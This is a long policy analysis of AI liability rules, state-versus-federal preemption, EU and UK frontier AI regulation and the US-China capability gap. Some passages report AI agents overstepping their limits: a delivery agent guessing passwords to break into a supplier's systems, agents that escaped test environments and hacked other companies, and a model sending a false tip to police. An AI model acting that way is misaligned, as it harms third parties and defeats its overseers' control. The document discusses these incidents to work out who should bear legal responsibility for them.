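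Finally, a defendant normally pays only for kinds of harm it could have foreseen. A general-purpose model has too many uses for its developer to list, so the developer might argue that nobody could have predicted a delivery agent would turn to hacking. The incidents of 2026 have weakened that argument, because every developer now knows that agents sometimes enter other people's systems. It would still be a strong defense if no model had caused that kind of harm before, as may well be true of the first catastrophe.

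Product liability is based on the product instead of the company's conduct. The injured party would have to show that the model is legally a product, that it was defective, and that the defect caused the loss. If the alleged defect is in the design, many states require proof that the developer could have built a safer version at reasonable cost.

Courts have only begun to settle whether AI is a product. In *Garcia v. Character.AI*, the court let a product liability claim go ahead against a chatbot's developer, according to UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*. Megan Garcia had sued after her 14-year-old son, who had formed an intense attachment to the chatbot, died by suicide. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court ruled on the question. The supplier's claim would also be harder than Garcia's because the supplier, unlike her son, was not using the product.

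Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, is more optimistic about existing law. According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), he testified at a Senate hearing on September 30 that state injury law is "flexible and adaptable enough" to handle new situations and that the Federal Trade Commission could act against unfair practices. He still encouraged Congress to make developers strictly liable.

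### What the bills would change

The table applies five possible rules to the supplier's claim against the developer. The AI LEAD Act is a Senate bill from 2025, and the CLAIM Act is a House draft from October 2026.

| Rule | What the supplier must prove | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence today | A duty of care, carelessness and causation | A careful developer owes nothing |
| Statutory duty of care (Senate draft, AI LEAD Act) | Carelessness and causation | Courts still have to decide what counts as careful |
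| Recklessness (Hawley-Murphy bill) | That the developer ignored a serious risk it knew about, and causation | Companies may prefer not to know |
| Strict liability (CLAIM Act) | Causation | A careful developer still pays |
| Safe harbor for audited developers | That the protection doesn't apply, plus whatever the ordinary rule requires | A lenient audit can leave the victim unpaid |

A statutory duty of care would establish that developers have legal obligations to strangers. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Dick Durbin, a Democrat, introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would make developers liable for "failure to exercise reasonable care" when that failure causes harm, as quoted in Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025). The act would also treat AI systems as products. The Trump America AI Act, a discussion draft from March 2026, would require both developers and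 the businesses that use their systems to prevent foreseeable harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). Any bill that creates such a duty should specify whether victims can sue when a company breaches it, or only the government can.

Hawley's newer bill with Chris Murphy, the AI Agent Accountability Act, addresses hacking. The main US hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to attribute to an agent acting on its own. Stanciuc reported that Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warned that current law might hold nobody responsible when an agent does something that would be a crime if a human did it. The bill would make operators and developers criminally and civilly liable, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026).

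Accounts of the bill differ on how badly a developer must behave to be liable. Hawley described liability for "reckless" design by developers and reckless deployment by users, according to Roll Call. Stanciuc describes liability for failing to put reasonable limits on a model's hacking skills, which sounds more like negligence. Recklessness would be much harder for the supplier to prove, because it usually means knowing about a serious risk and ignoring it. The supplier would need something like an internal memo warning that the agents guess passwords, and a developer that never tested for password guessing would have no such memo. Requiring recklessness is sensible before sending someone to prison, but requiring it for compensation could reward companies that avoid looking for problems.

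Rep. Lori Trahan's draft Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act, which Targeted News Service dates to October 7, would make it easier for injured people to sue. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, emphasizes that it would help third parties. According to Stanciuc, developers would be responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care, which is strict liability. The supplier would mainly need to trace the damage to the developer's model.

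The Conversation's *The Legal Standard of "Strict Liability" Could Help Rein in AI* (2026) argues that strict liability would shift risk from society to the companies seeking vast revenues. It would also reward developers for inventing safeguards. Suppose a developer takes every reasonable precaution and its agents still do $50 million of damage to strangers each year. Under negligence it owes nothing, because no court would call it careless for lacking a safeguard that nobody has invented. Under strict liability it owes all $50 million, so it gains by spending $20 million a year on a new safeguard that halves the damage.

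Rep. Sara Jacobs announced that the SAFE AI Act would include civil penalties, which go to the government, not the supplier. Legislators should check whether the draft that followed makes developers strictly liable for a model's unintended acts against third parties, and how it defines "unintended". Limiting strict liability to those acts would make sense because customers can negotiate risk in their contracts, and a person who deliberately uses a model to attack someone has already broken the law. But the developer's share of the blame for deliberate misuse needs its own rule, because the Institute for Law & AI told senators that existing law will do too little to deter criminals from using AI.

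### Protection for companies that pass an audit

A safe harbor does the opposite by protecting companies from lawsuits if they meet stated conditions. The RISE Act, a 2025 Senate bill, would make developers "immune from civil liability for errors" when a professional such as a doctor or lawyer uses their product to serve a client. In return, the developer would have to publish documentation that includes the product's known limitations and failure modes, according to the text on congress.wiki. The immunity would not cover recklessness or willful misconduct. The bill requires disclosure but not an audit. It would not affect the supplier's case, because no professional was serving a client.

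An audit-based safe harbor would give companies a strong reason to be audited, even without a law requiring it. But developers usually pay their auditors. Where they do, Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, expects that only the uncertain prospect of later lawsuits will discourage them from hiring an auditor who will approve anything. If passing the audit also prevents those lawsuits, nothing will discourage them. Under the July FRONTIER Act's protections for auditors, the supplier might then be unable to sue the auditor either.

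A narrower safe harbor would avoid most of this. Passing a rigorous audit could protect a developer from punitive damages while leaving it liable for the victim's actual losses. The NTIA, a Commerce Department agency, has asked whether companies that disclose incidents should receive some protection. Congress could create a second safe harbor for them by barring victims from using a prompt incident report as proof of fault. American courts already treat repairs made after an accident this way, so that fear of a lawsuit doesn't discourage repairs.

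The June House draft, by contrast, would have preserved state common-law remedies, including product liability claims, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026). It would not have shielded developers from ordinary injury suits.

### When the damage exceeds the company's assets

All these rules assume the company can pay. Suppose releasing a model carries a 0.1% chance of causing $100 billion of harm, and the developer has $20 billion in assets. If the harm occurred, the developer would go bankrupt after paying $20 billion, and the victims would bear the remaining $80 billion.

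Expected harm: 0.1% × $100 billion = $100 million

Expected cost to the developer: 0.1% × $20 billion = $20 million

A $60 million safeguard that removed the danger would make the public much better off, but the developer would spend three times what it saved. Replacing negligence with strict liability doesn't change this, because the company still can't pay more than its assets. Without a fine, each company in the earlier two-company example would test only if it expected to pay more than $40 billion for an accident, and no court can collect that from a company with $20 billion. A richer company could also create the problem deliberately by putting a risky model in a subsidiary with few assets, so a liability law should make parent companies liable for harm their subsidiaries cause.

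Compulsory insurance is the usual remedy for drivers, who can also do more damage than they can pay for. A developer that had to insure the full $100 billion would pay a premium of at least $100 million. If the insurer could tell that the $60 million safeguard worked, it would charge far less for a model that had it, and the developer would buy the safeguard. This works only if the insurer can judge the safeguard and can pay $100 billion.

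Insurers seem unlikely to offer anything close to that amount. In October 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, though one of its sources said the true figure was much lower. Even $300 million would cover only 0.3% of the harm in the example. The following month, the newspaper reported that AIG, W. R. Berkley and another large insurer had asked regulators to let them exclude AI claims from some policies. Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, began offering optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. Insurers rely on most customers having no claim, so they particularly fear that one faulty model could cause losses at thousands of customers on the same day.

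Specialist insurers sell AI policies with limits in the tens of millions of dollars. A law could therefore require developers to carry enough insurance to pay someone like the supplier, which would help most when the developer was small. Requiring full cover for a catastrophe would effectively ban release unless the government provided the cover.

### Charging for near misses

Weil proposed another remedy in a 2024 paper, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Courts would award punitive damages after smaller accidents that could easily have been catastrophic, because they can't collect enough after an actual catastrophe.

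In the example, the developer ignores $80 million of the expected harm because it could never pay for that part. Suppose the same model also has a 4% chance of causing a warning accident, with $10 million in actual damage. Punitive damages of $2 billion for that accident would add the missing $80 million to the developer's expected liability (4% of $2 billion). The developer could pay that much, so it would have good reason to buy the safeguard.

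The Constitution probably prevents a jury from awarding it. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the victim's compensation would be lawful. An award of nine times $10 million would be $90 million, and a 4% chance of paying that adds only $3.6 million to the developer's expected costs. The jury would also have to estimate how close the accident came to disaster, which experts can't yet do reliably.

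Congress could instead write a penalty for near misses into the statute, because courts usually defer more to penalties that a legislature has fixed in advance. The penalty should be much smaller for companies that report quickly, to avoid discouraging disclosure.

### A shared fund, as in nuclear power

The American nuclear industry has a third arrangement. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, as amended, the owner of a large nuclear plant must buy $500 million of private insurance. If an accident at any plant costs more than that, every reactor's owner contributes up to about $166 million per reactor. With roughly 95 reactors, the two layers come to about $16 billion. The industry owes nothing beyond that, and Congress decides what further help victims receive.

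There are far fewer frontier developers, so each would have to promise much more. Suppose five developers each agree to contribute $10 billion if another member causes a catastrophe. After a $100 billion accident, the responsible company pays its $20 billion and the other four pay $40 billion in total. The victims still lose $40 billion, compared with $80 billion without the fund.

The fund gives its other members a reason to inspect the responsible company, because together they face an expected cost of $40 million from that company's model. It doesn't directly make the company itself more careful, since the company's own expected cost is still $20 million. Nuclear operators set up an institute to inspect one another's plants after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. AI companies would be more reluctant to open their research to direct competitors, and they could use a shared inspector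 to keep newcomers out. The inspector would therefore need to be independent of the members and required to admit any developer that met published conditions.

Legislators should be wary of copying the nuclear industry's cap on total liability. The cap persuaded private companies to build reactors, but it also left the public bearing the largest risks. AI developers are already investing heavily without such a cap.

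### Dividing the bill

Several parties contributed to the supplier's $12 million loss. The developer trained the model and chose its safeguards. The software firm turned it into an agent, and the freight company decided what the agent could access. The dispatcher made an ordinary request, and employers are normally liable for their employees' mistakes.

The AI LEAD Act would divide these parties into developers and deployers. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee, developers include anyone who "substantially modifies" a covered product, and a deployer is anyone who "uses or operates" one. The software firm could therefore count as a developer if its changes were substantial, and the freight company would be a deployer.

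A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) is clearer about who is liable first. It treats the frontier developer as the manufacturer unless someone else "substantially and unforeseeably alters" the AI model, and the developer can never argue in its defense that the model "acted on its own". Developers, distributors and deployers can be jointly and severally liable, so the victim may collect the full amount from any one of them, and that company can then recover the others' shares.

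Suppose a court assigns 50% of the blame to the developer, 30% to the software firm and 20% to the freight company, so they owe $6 million, $3.6 million and $2.4 million respectively. The software firm goes bankrupt after paying $600,000. If each company owes only its own share, the supplier is $3 million short. Under joint and several liability, the supplier can collect the missing $3 million from the developer or the freight company. Both chose to do business with the software firm and the supplier did not, which helps justify a rule that may seem unfair to them.

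Each party's share should depend on the facts. If the software firm had switched off a safeguard against guessing passwords, it should pay most of the bill. If the dispatcher had told the agent to get into the supplier's system by any means, the freight company should pay most of it, and the hacking laws might apply too.

Some proposals would protect deployers and end users. Under the AI LEAD Act, deployers could ask a court to dismiss them from a case if the developer is available and solvent, according to National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025). Pearson (2026) would shield end users from negligence claims because AI models are so complex and unpredictable. Such protection is fair to the dispatcher, who had no way of knowing what the agent would do, but less convincing for the freight company, which could easily have prevented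 the accident by restricting the agent to the company's own systems. Hawley's suggestion to make operators liable only for reckless deployment would have a similar weakness.

Developers have also tried to shift responsibility to users. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) reports that in June 2026 a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries and rejected the defense that "users can check for themselves". The ruling does not bind American courts, but the defense would be even weaker against the supplier, who had nothing to check.

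Companies can use contracts to undo whatever division of liability Congress chooses. A developer might require a software firm to reimburse it for every claim, and the firm might have to accept because only a few companies sell comparable models. The Future of Life Institute would void contracts that shift a frontier developer's liability onto other businesses. That seems too broad, since a large bank might reasonably accept some risk for a lower price. Congress could instead void these clauses only when the business accepting the risk is too small to pay the claims or insure against them.

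### Open-weight models and small developers

The most serious objection to strict liability is that it could lead developers to stop publishing open-weight models. Suppose people download a model a million times, and each copy has a one-in-a-million chance per year of doing $10 million of damage. The expected damage is $10 million a year. A company selling access to the same model could cover this by charging a million customers $10 a year each, and it could correct the model after the first accident. A publisher that gives its model away has no such income and can't correct copies people have already downloaded. It may reasonably decide to stop publishing, and the public would lose benefits that the publisher was never paid for.

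Exempting open-weight models would leave strangers to pay the $10 million, and any developer could escape liability by publishing its weights. The Future of Life Institute's exception for unforeseeable changes wouldn't help publishers much, because they can foresee that some users will remove a model's safeguards. A fairer rule would make whoever runs a copy pay first, and hold the publisher strictly liable only for harm caused by the unmodified model. If someone else's changes caused the harm, the publisher would pay only if it had been careless in publishing the model. Applying the rule only above the frontier threshold would exempt most models that researchers and small companies publish.

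Without compulsory insurance, liability favors companies with few assets, not rich ones as critics worry. For the model with a 0.1% chance of causing $100 billion of harm, a company with $200 billion in assets expects to pay the full expected cost of $100 million, while a start-up with $1 billion expects to pay only $1 million because it can't pay more than it has. Compulsory insurance removes that advantage, but the start-up may then have trouble finding or affording cover. Legislators therefore have to choose between letting small companies take risks they can't pay for and making it harder for them to compete. A modest insurance requirement, with a public fund to cover harm beyond the insured amount, would make it easier for small companies to compete, though developers should pay into the fund according to the risk of their models.

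Reason argued that Hawley's AI bills would set back American AI and the economy. Supporters of liability can reply that it spares the government from choosing technical rules. Congress would not have to name a test or decide how an agent should handle passwords, and a company with a better method could adopt it without asking permission.

That reply is much stronger for strict liability than for negligence. In a negligence case, a judge or jury has to decide, years later, what careful AI development would have looked like. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025) argues that judges lack the tools to do this consistently. Under strict liability, the court would only have to decide whether the agent caused the supplier's loss and how large the loss was.

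## Deciding which government makes the rules

State legislatures, Congress and foreign governments could all make developers strictly liable and require audits and incident reports. A developer usually trains a model once and sells it everywhere, so a strict rule in one important market can affect customers in all the others. Legislators therefore have to decide both what to require and how much to let other governments regulate.

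In the United States, Congress can override state law, which lawyers call preemption, because the Constitution makes federal law supreme. If Congress sets a floor, every developer owes the federal duties and states may add stricter ones. If it sets a ceiling, the federal duties replace the states' own, even where those were stricter.

The June 2026 House draft would give developers 15 days to report most incidents, according to Roll Call, while New York's law gives them 72 hours. If a developer discovered an incident on March 1, 2027, it would still have to tell New York by March 4 if the federal rule were a floor, but could wait until March 16 to report it if the federal rule were a ceiling.

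A ceiling can also make the law stricter. The June draft would allow fines of $1 million a day, whereas California can fine a company at most $1 million per violation. The draft would also require an outside review twice a year, which neither New York nor California requires. Legislators have to compare the federal and state versions of each duty to tell whether an override weakens the law.

### From a ten-year ban to no override

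The first attempt to block state AI rules was a ten-year moratorium on most of them, which the House passed in 2025 as part of a budget bill. It created no federal duties for developers in return. The Senate removed the moratorium from the bill by 99 votes to 1.

In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal funding from states with "onerous" ones, according to CSIS. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, so the task force has to persuade a judge that the law conflicts with the Constitution or an existing federal statute. In March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a light national framework that would override existing and future state laws.

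| Proposal | State laws it would override | Federal duties for developers |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | Most state AI rules, for ten years | None |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 draft | Laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, for three years | Safety frameworks, audits and incident reports |
| Senate draft, September 2026 | Laws on certain AI risks; no published text | Duty of care, with a government power to block models |
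| SAFE draft, MONITOR Act and revised FRONTIER Act, late 2026 | No stronger state laws | Evaluations, with a government power to block models |

The June draft was much narrower than the moratorium because it left states free to regulate how people use AI. Rep. Lori Trahan's office said the draft would displace a California law that makes developers summarize their training data, and part of another California law on watermarks. The office also said that the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", and that state attorneys general could enforce the new federal standards. Roll Call noted that the bill itself does not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it.

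Safety groups objected anyway. Americans for Responsible Innovation ran advertisements in Trahan's home state, and its president, Brad Carson, called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn the current minimum standard into a maximum. The July FRONTIER Act still aimed for uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to the sponsors' summary quoted by Ripon Advance.

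By December, the three newest bills had dropped the override, a change that Hashim and colleagues called "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". The override may still return, because the Senate draft included one in September and a bill that requires 60 Senate votes will need some from Republicans who want one.

### The case for one rulebook

A company can't sensibly train a different frontier model for each state, the way it can print different labels. If California limited the computing power that companies use for research, as its SB 27 would allow, it would slow the development of products sold in Texas, whose voters don't elect California's legislature. *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*, from the center-right think tank American Action Forum, argues that frontier model development suits a uniform federal framework because it benefits from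 scale and raises national security concerns. States have more experience with harms to consumers.

So far, the patchwork is less of a burden than one would expect from this argument. Because the laws in California, New York and Illinois have the same basic structure, a developer can comply with all three by following the strictest rule on each point. This would be impossible only if two states made incompatible demands, for example if one required the developer to publish test results that another required it to keep secret. Such conflicts become more likely as more states pass laws, and Michigan and Massachusetts have considered their own.

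State laws also give Congress evidence. CSIS describes the states as test beds and argues that building on their experience could bring a national law sooner. From 2028, Congress will be able to see what outside audits in Illinois cost and whether they find anything, unless it has already overridden the Illinois law.

### Overriding state law too early

If the SAFE AI Act became law in January 2027 with a ceiling that took effect immediately, the New York and Illinois laws that had just come into force would stop applying to frontier developers. Most of the federal rules would not begin until July 2028, so for 18 months developers would have fewer duties than if Congress had done nothing. A ceiling attached to the July FRONTIER Act could leave a longer gap, because that act's duty to hire a licensed verifier might never begin.

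Congress could prevent this by letting each state duty lapse only when the matching federal duty takes effect. New York's reporting deadline would then remain in force until a federal office was ready to receive reports. The state duty should also take effect again if the federal one expires or a court strikes it down. The June draft would end both its override of state laws and CAISI's authority after three years. Unless Congress renewed them, developers would again be subject to whatever state laws remained.

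An early override could also make it harder to strengthen the federal law later. The possibility of stricter rules in large states now gives developers a reason to support a federal bill. Once Congress has removed that threat, they can keep a weak law in place by doing nothing. Hashim similarly warned that the bill Anthropic circulated in October could forestall stronger regulation.

Supporters of strong federal rules still have reason to consider overriding state laws, because that may be the most valuable concession they can offer Republicans and the industry. They would gain little by exchanging it for disclosure rules that the states already have, but much more if they got independent testing and a power to block dangerous models.

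Any federal override of state law will also need a clearer boundary than "development". American Action Forum notes that developers keep changing a model after release, and that most consumer AI products run on frontier models. Suppose a state requires chatbots to refuse to help children harm themselves, and the developer can comply only by retraining its model. The rule concerns use, but the developer could argue that it regulates development. Congress could avoid years of litigation by listing the duties it means to replace, such as publishing a frontier safety framework, and leaving everything else to the states.

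### What the European Union requires

The European Union's AI Act sets a single body of binding rules. It largely prevents the 27 member states from adding their own rules for the models it covers, but in return they got a law with substantial duties. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the rules on general-purpose models.

Every provider of a general-purpose model, the Act's term for a company that develops one and puts it on the market, has to adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of models with systemic risk have further duties:

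- They must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the computing threshold, or of learning that they will.
- They must test the model, including by attacking its safeguards, and reduce any systemic risks they find.
- They must report serious incidents without undue delay.
- They must protect the model against theft.

The Act does not require providers to get approval before releasing a model, and CSIS notes that it doesn't require outside evaluations either. The Act covers more kinds of harm than the American laws, including large-scale manipulation and violations of rights. A provider based outside the EU generally has to appoint a representative inside it, which gives officials someone to hold responsible if the company has no European office.

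A voluntary code of practice describes one way to comply. It gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model's weights. California's law doesn't require companies to report such a theft until someone is hurt. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the code in 2025, while Meta refused.

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market and fine their providers, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million maximum applies only to companies with turnover below €500 million, which would include a well-funded laboratory with no sales, the kind of developer that several American proposals leave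 out.

The Commission may soon use these powers. According to a Bloomberg report of December 4, relayed by Reuters, the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, after both companies disclosed that their agents had left test environments and hacked other systems. By mid-October, it had reportedly asked both companies how they contain and test their models (The Next Web, *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*, 2026).

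Some lawyers argue that the Act doesn't apply to such tests. It exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, which could cover an unreleased model that escaped during an evaluation. The exemption excludes "testing in real world conditions", and the Commission could argue that a test became real-world testing when the model entered another company's computers. The developers could reply that the Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial outside a laboratory, and that nobody planned these break-ins.

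The exemption is a weaker defense for models already on sale. Claude Haiku 4.5 had been on the market for months when it sent its false tip to the Philadelphia police. But the Commission would still have to show that Anthropic had broken a duty under the Act, and a single spam message is poor evidence of systemic risk.

The exemption should end once a model can reach outside systems, whether or not the developer intended it to. The testing exclusion in the AI Kill Switch Act needs the same change.

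### Britain's ten gaps

Britain has a respected testing body, the AI Security Institute (AISI), but no law on frontier AI. In *Guardrails for growth* (November 18, 2026), Parliament's cross-party Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee points out that AISI is not a regulator and depends on companies' cooperation. Voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee that AISI will see a model before release, or settle what happens if AISI considers a model dangerous and its developer disagrees.

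The committee identified ten gaps. The table pairs each with a law or proposal elsewhere that tries to fill it.

| Gap in Britain | Nearest law or proposal elsewhere |
|---|---|
| Definitions of harm and acceptable risk | July FRONTIER Act's comparison of risks and benefits |
| Legal power to get access to models | EU AI Act |
| Independent verification of safety claims | Illinois SB 315 |
| Controls on internal use, training and containment | SAFE AI Act draft |
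| Evidence of safety before release | MONITOR Act |
| Mandatory incident reporting | California, New York and Illinois laws; EU AI Act |
| Power to restrict or halt a model's use | EU AI Act |
| Safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse | MONITOR Act, if its licensing covers open-weight models |
| Liability and redress | CLAIM Act draft |
| Protection for whistleblowers | California SB 53 |

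Filling most of these gaps would take a regulator with legal powers. Parliament could create a new one or give the powers to AISI. The PoliticsHome opinion piece *Labour must deliver its promised AI bill* recommends using AISI, which would avoid having two bodies compete for the same few experts. But companies now show AISI unreleased models partly because it can't punish them, and they might share less if it could. A separate regulator could ask for AISI's technical opinion and make the enforcement decisions itself.

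The committee also argues that no single law would be enough, and suggests combining targeted rules with a general duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights for the public, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention. In September, another committee, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, had already called for immediate action. Its *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) dealt mostly with present harms such as discrimination, and the committee complained that large developers have far too much freedom to pass liability on to the businesses that use their systems.

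Other parliamentarians want to go much further. On September 11, more than 70 MPs and peers asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to back a bill by the Labour MP Alex Sobel that would ban the development, deployment and operation of superintelligence. They included 15 former ministers (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The government refused. Sobel had introduced the bill under a procedure that lets backbenchers make a short speech but rarely produces a law.

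Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the country had in effect already banned superintelligence, because it lacks the data centers needed to build such a system and because copyright law makes training a frontier model illegal. John Buyers, a lawyer quoted in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026), thought Narayan was overstating the law. A developer that trains on unlicensed material in Britain risks a lawsuit from copyright owners, but it is not banned from training.

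Copyright law also does little about models trained abroad. When the picture agency Getty Images sued the developer Stability AI in London, it dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain. Part of Sobel's ban would have the same limit, because Britain could stop a company from building superintelligence in Manchester but not in California. Britain would have more influence over what companies sell to British customers.

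### The government's answer

Labour once planned to use that influence. PoliticsHome quotes Peter Kyle, then a senior Labour politician, promising to "legislate to require the Frontier AI labs to release their safety data". Narayan (2026), writing to Liam Byrne, the business committee's chair, promised only to keep "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

On November 30, Burnham went further and set out four principles to a parliamentary committee: people should stay in control of AI, developers should be open about risks and report incidents rapidly, independent experts should check developers' work, and AI should serve good ends. He suggested that the experts might work inside the companies, according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). But he offered the principles as the start of a conversation about global rules, to continue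 while Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027.

Six days later, Business Secretary Jonathan Reynolds told the BBC that Britain should not legally require independent testing before release. He said the difficulty would be if Britain took a legal step and "as a result of that, lost access to the frontier models". In his view, no country could pass such a law on its own. Officials also feared that AISI could lose its early access to American models if Britain set up a new regulator, according to *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models* (Constantin, 2026). Byrne replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

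Reynolds and Burnham could both be right if an international agreement comes soon. If it doesn't, Britain will have endorsed independent checks but not required them.

### When a market can set conditions

A developer will usually accept a country's conditions if meeting them costs less than the profit it makes there. Anthropic's latest quarterly revenue is equivalent to about $68 billion a year. Suppose a company of that size gets 3% of its revenue from Britain and 15% from the EU, close to their shares of the world economy, and keeps 40% of revenue after paying to run its models. Leaving Britain would cost it about $0.8 billion a year, and leaving the EU about $4.1 billion.

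| Condition of sale | Annual cost to the developer | Worth staying in Britain? | Worth staying in the EU? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports and an independent test | $50 million | Yes | Yes |
| A limit on training that cuts worldwide profit by 5% | $1.4 billion | No | Yes |
| A limit on training that cuts worldwide profit by 20% | $5.4 billion | No | No |

The shares and costs are invented, but the example shows the difference between two kinds of rule. A test or a report costs roughly the same wherever the developer sells, and Britain is large enough to require one. A limit on training reduces the company's income everywhere, so a medium-sized market can't impose it alone. Reynolds's argument is therefore a sound objection to a British limit on the pace of development, but a much weaker one to the testing duty he rejected.

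Penalties can also drive a company away. An EU-style fine of 3% of worldwide turnover would cost this company about $2 billion, equal to a year of its British revenue. A developer that feared an unpredictable regulator might leave even if it expected to comply. Britain could reduce that risk by basing its maximum fine on British revenue and reserving higher penalties for deliberate deception.

A company might also leave Britain, even at a loss, to discourage larger countries from copying the rule. But it would lose customers to any rival that stayed, and it might struggle to win them back. Burnham told the committee that he had spoken to leading developers, including Anthropic, and that some people in the industry thought intervention was needed. They may have had something milder than a British statute in mind, but their views make a joint boycott of a modest testing law less likely.

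### What developers have withheld from Europe

Reynolds's concern has some support from Europe, where companies have repeatedly delayed AI products. Google opened its chatbot Bard to American and British users in March 2023 but kept it out of the EU until July, while privacy regulators asked questions. Apple brought its AI features to European iPhones about five months after American ones and blamed the delay on EU competition law. Meta went further in 2024, when it denied companies and individuals based in the EU a license to its new open-weight models that could interpret images, though people in Europe could still use products that other companies built with them.

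These cases show that developers will hold products back, but most of the delays lasted months, and the main disputes concerned privacy or competition. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models did not apply until August 2025, so none of the three cases is direct evidence about frontier safety rules. Three leading developers signed the EU's code, which suggests that they preferred compliance to withdrawal, though they signed a year before the Commission could fine anyone.

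A delay of a few months matters more than it used to. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every 3.6 months, as METR estimated, it will more than double while a country waits four months for a new model. A British law should therefore give officials a short deadline to respond and let developers submit the results of tests they have already done for the EU or the American government.

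Britain can also lose access to AI models without passing a law. OpenAI withheld its video generator Sora from Britain and the EU for almost three months from December 2024. Because of a US government order to Anthropic in June 2026, British customers lost access to the company's two most advanced models for more than two weeks.

The concern about AISI is harder to dismiss. A developer that now shows the institute its models weeks before release could stop doing so and keep selling in Britain without losing revenue. AISI would then have less time to warn the government about a model's hacking skills. Parliament could make early access a condition of sale, but a developer could comply by testing in Britain last and releasing there a month later than elsewhere. It could also provide only what the law required and end the informal cooperation that now helps AISI's researchers. The government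 should ask developers privately which duties would lead them to reduce that cooperation, and publish as much of their answers as it can.

Illinois will soon provide a better test of Reynolds's claim than any of the European delays. Its economy is about a third the size of Britain's, and its law will require large developers to have outside audits from January 2028. The comparison is imperfect because cutting off one American state would be more awkward than leaving a separate country. But if developers keep selling in Illinois after the audits begin, it will be harder to argue that Britain would lose access by imposing a similar duty.

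## Weighing national security on both sides

Britain's government fears losing access to the best AI models, while the fear in Washington is that China will build them first. Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican whose House committee would handle most frontier AI bills, said in September that it would be "extremely naive and extremely dangerous" to limit American developers and expect China to do the same, as White reported.

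This argument is strongest if AI is about to do much of the work of building better AI. A country whose models speed up AI research would get its next models sooner, so a lead of a few months could grow until no rival could close it. The leader would also have an advantage in hacking, intelligence and weapons design. A month's delay now could then matter more than a year's delay did a decade ago. A rule that bound only American companies might leave a government that never adopted it with the most capable model.

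The opposing argument starts from the same premise, that a model could be powerful enough to decide a contest between countries. Such a model would also be dangerous if a spy stole it, a terrorist misused it or its developer lost control of it, so accountability rules would be part of the country's defenses. Rep. Greg Casar, who wants a pause, goes further and calls the competition "not an arms race that you win", but people who want to win it can still support rules against theft and loss of control.

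President Trump's June order on advanced AI reflects part of each argument. It treats AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The practical question for legislators is how much a particular rule would reduce America's lead, and whether it would make theft or misuse less likely.

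### How far Chinese models trail

In April 2026, CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, and put it about eight months behind the American frontier. CAISI's method, which comes from school examinations, gives each model an ability score and each task a difficulty score, and the chance of success depends on the difference between them. DeepSeek's model scored 800, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Every 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 14 times those of DeepSeek's model. On a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

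DeepSeek's published results suggested a gap closer to two months, but CAISI also used tests that developers could not have seen. In its technical paper, DeepSeek conceded a lag of three to six months, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*.

In July, another Chinese company, Moonshot, released Kimi K3, which beat the leading Anthropic and OpenAI models in one test of building web pages, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). In June, Bloomberg Intelligence had measured the performance gap at a record low of 6%, compared with an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year (*China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, 2026). In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-run newspaper China Daily, put the gap at about 3%.

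British and American government testers found that Kimi K3 trailed the leading American models by a wide margin on offensive hacking tasks, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. CAISI based its hacking score on a single benchmark of 41 tasks, so the size of that gap is uncertain.

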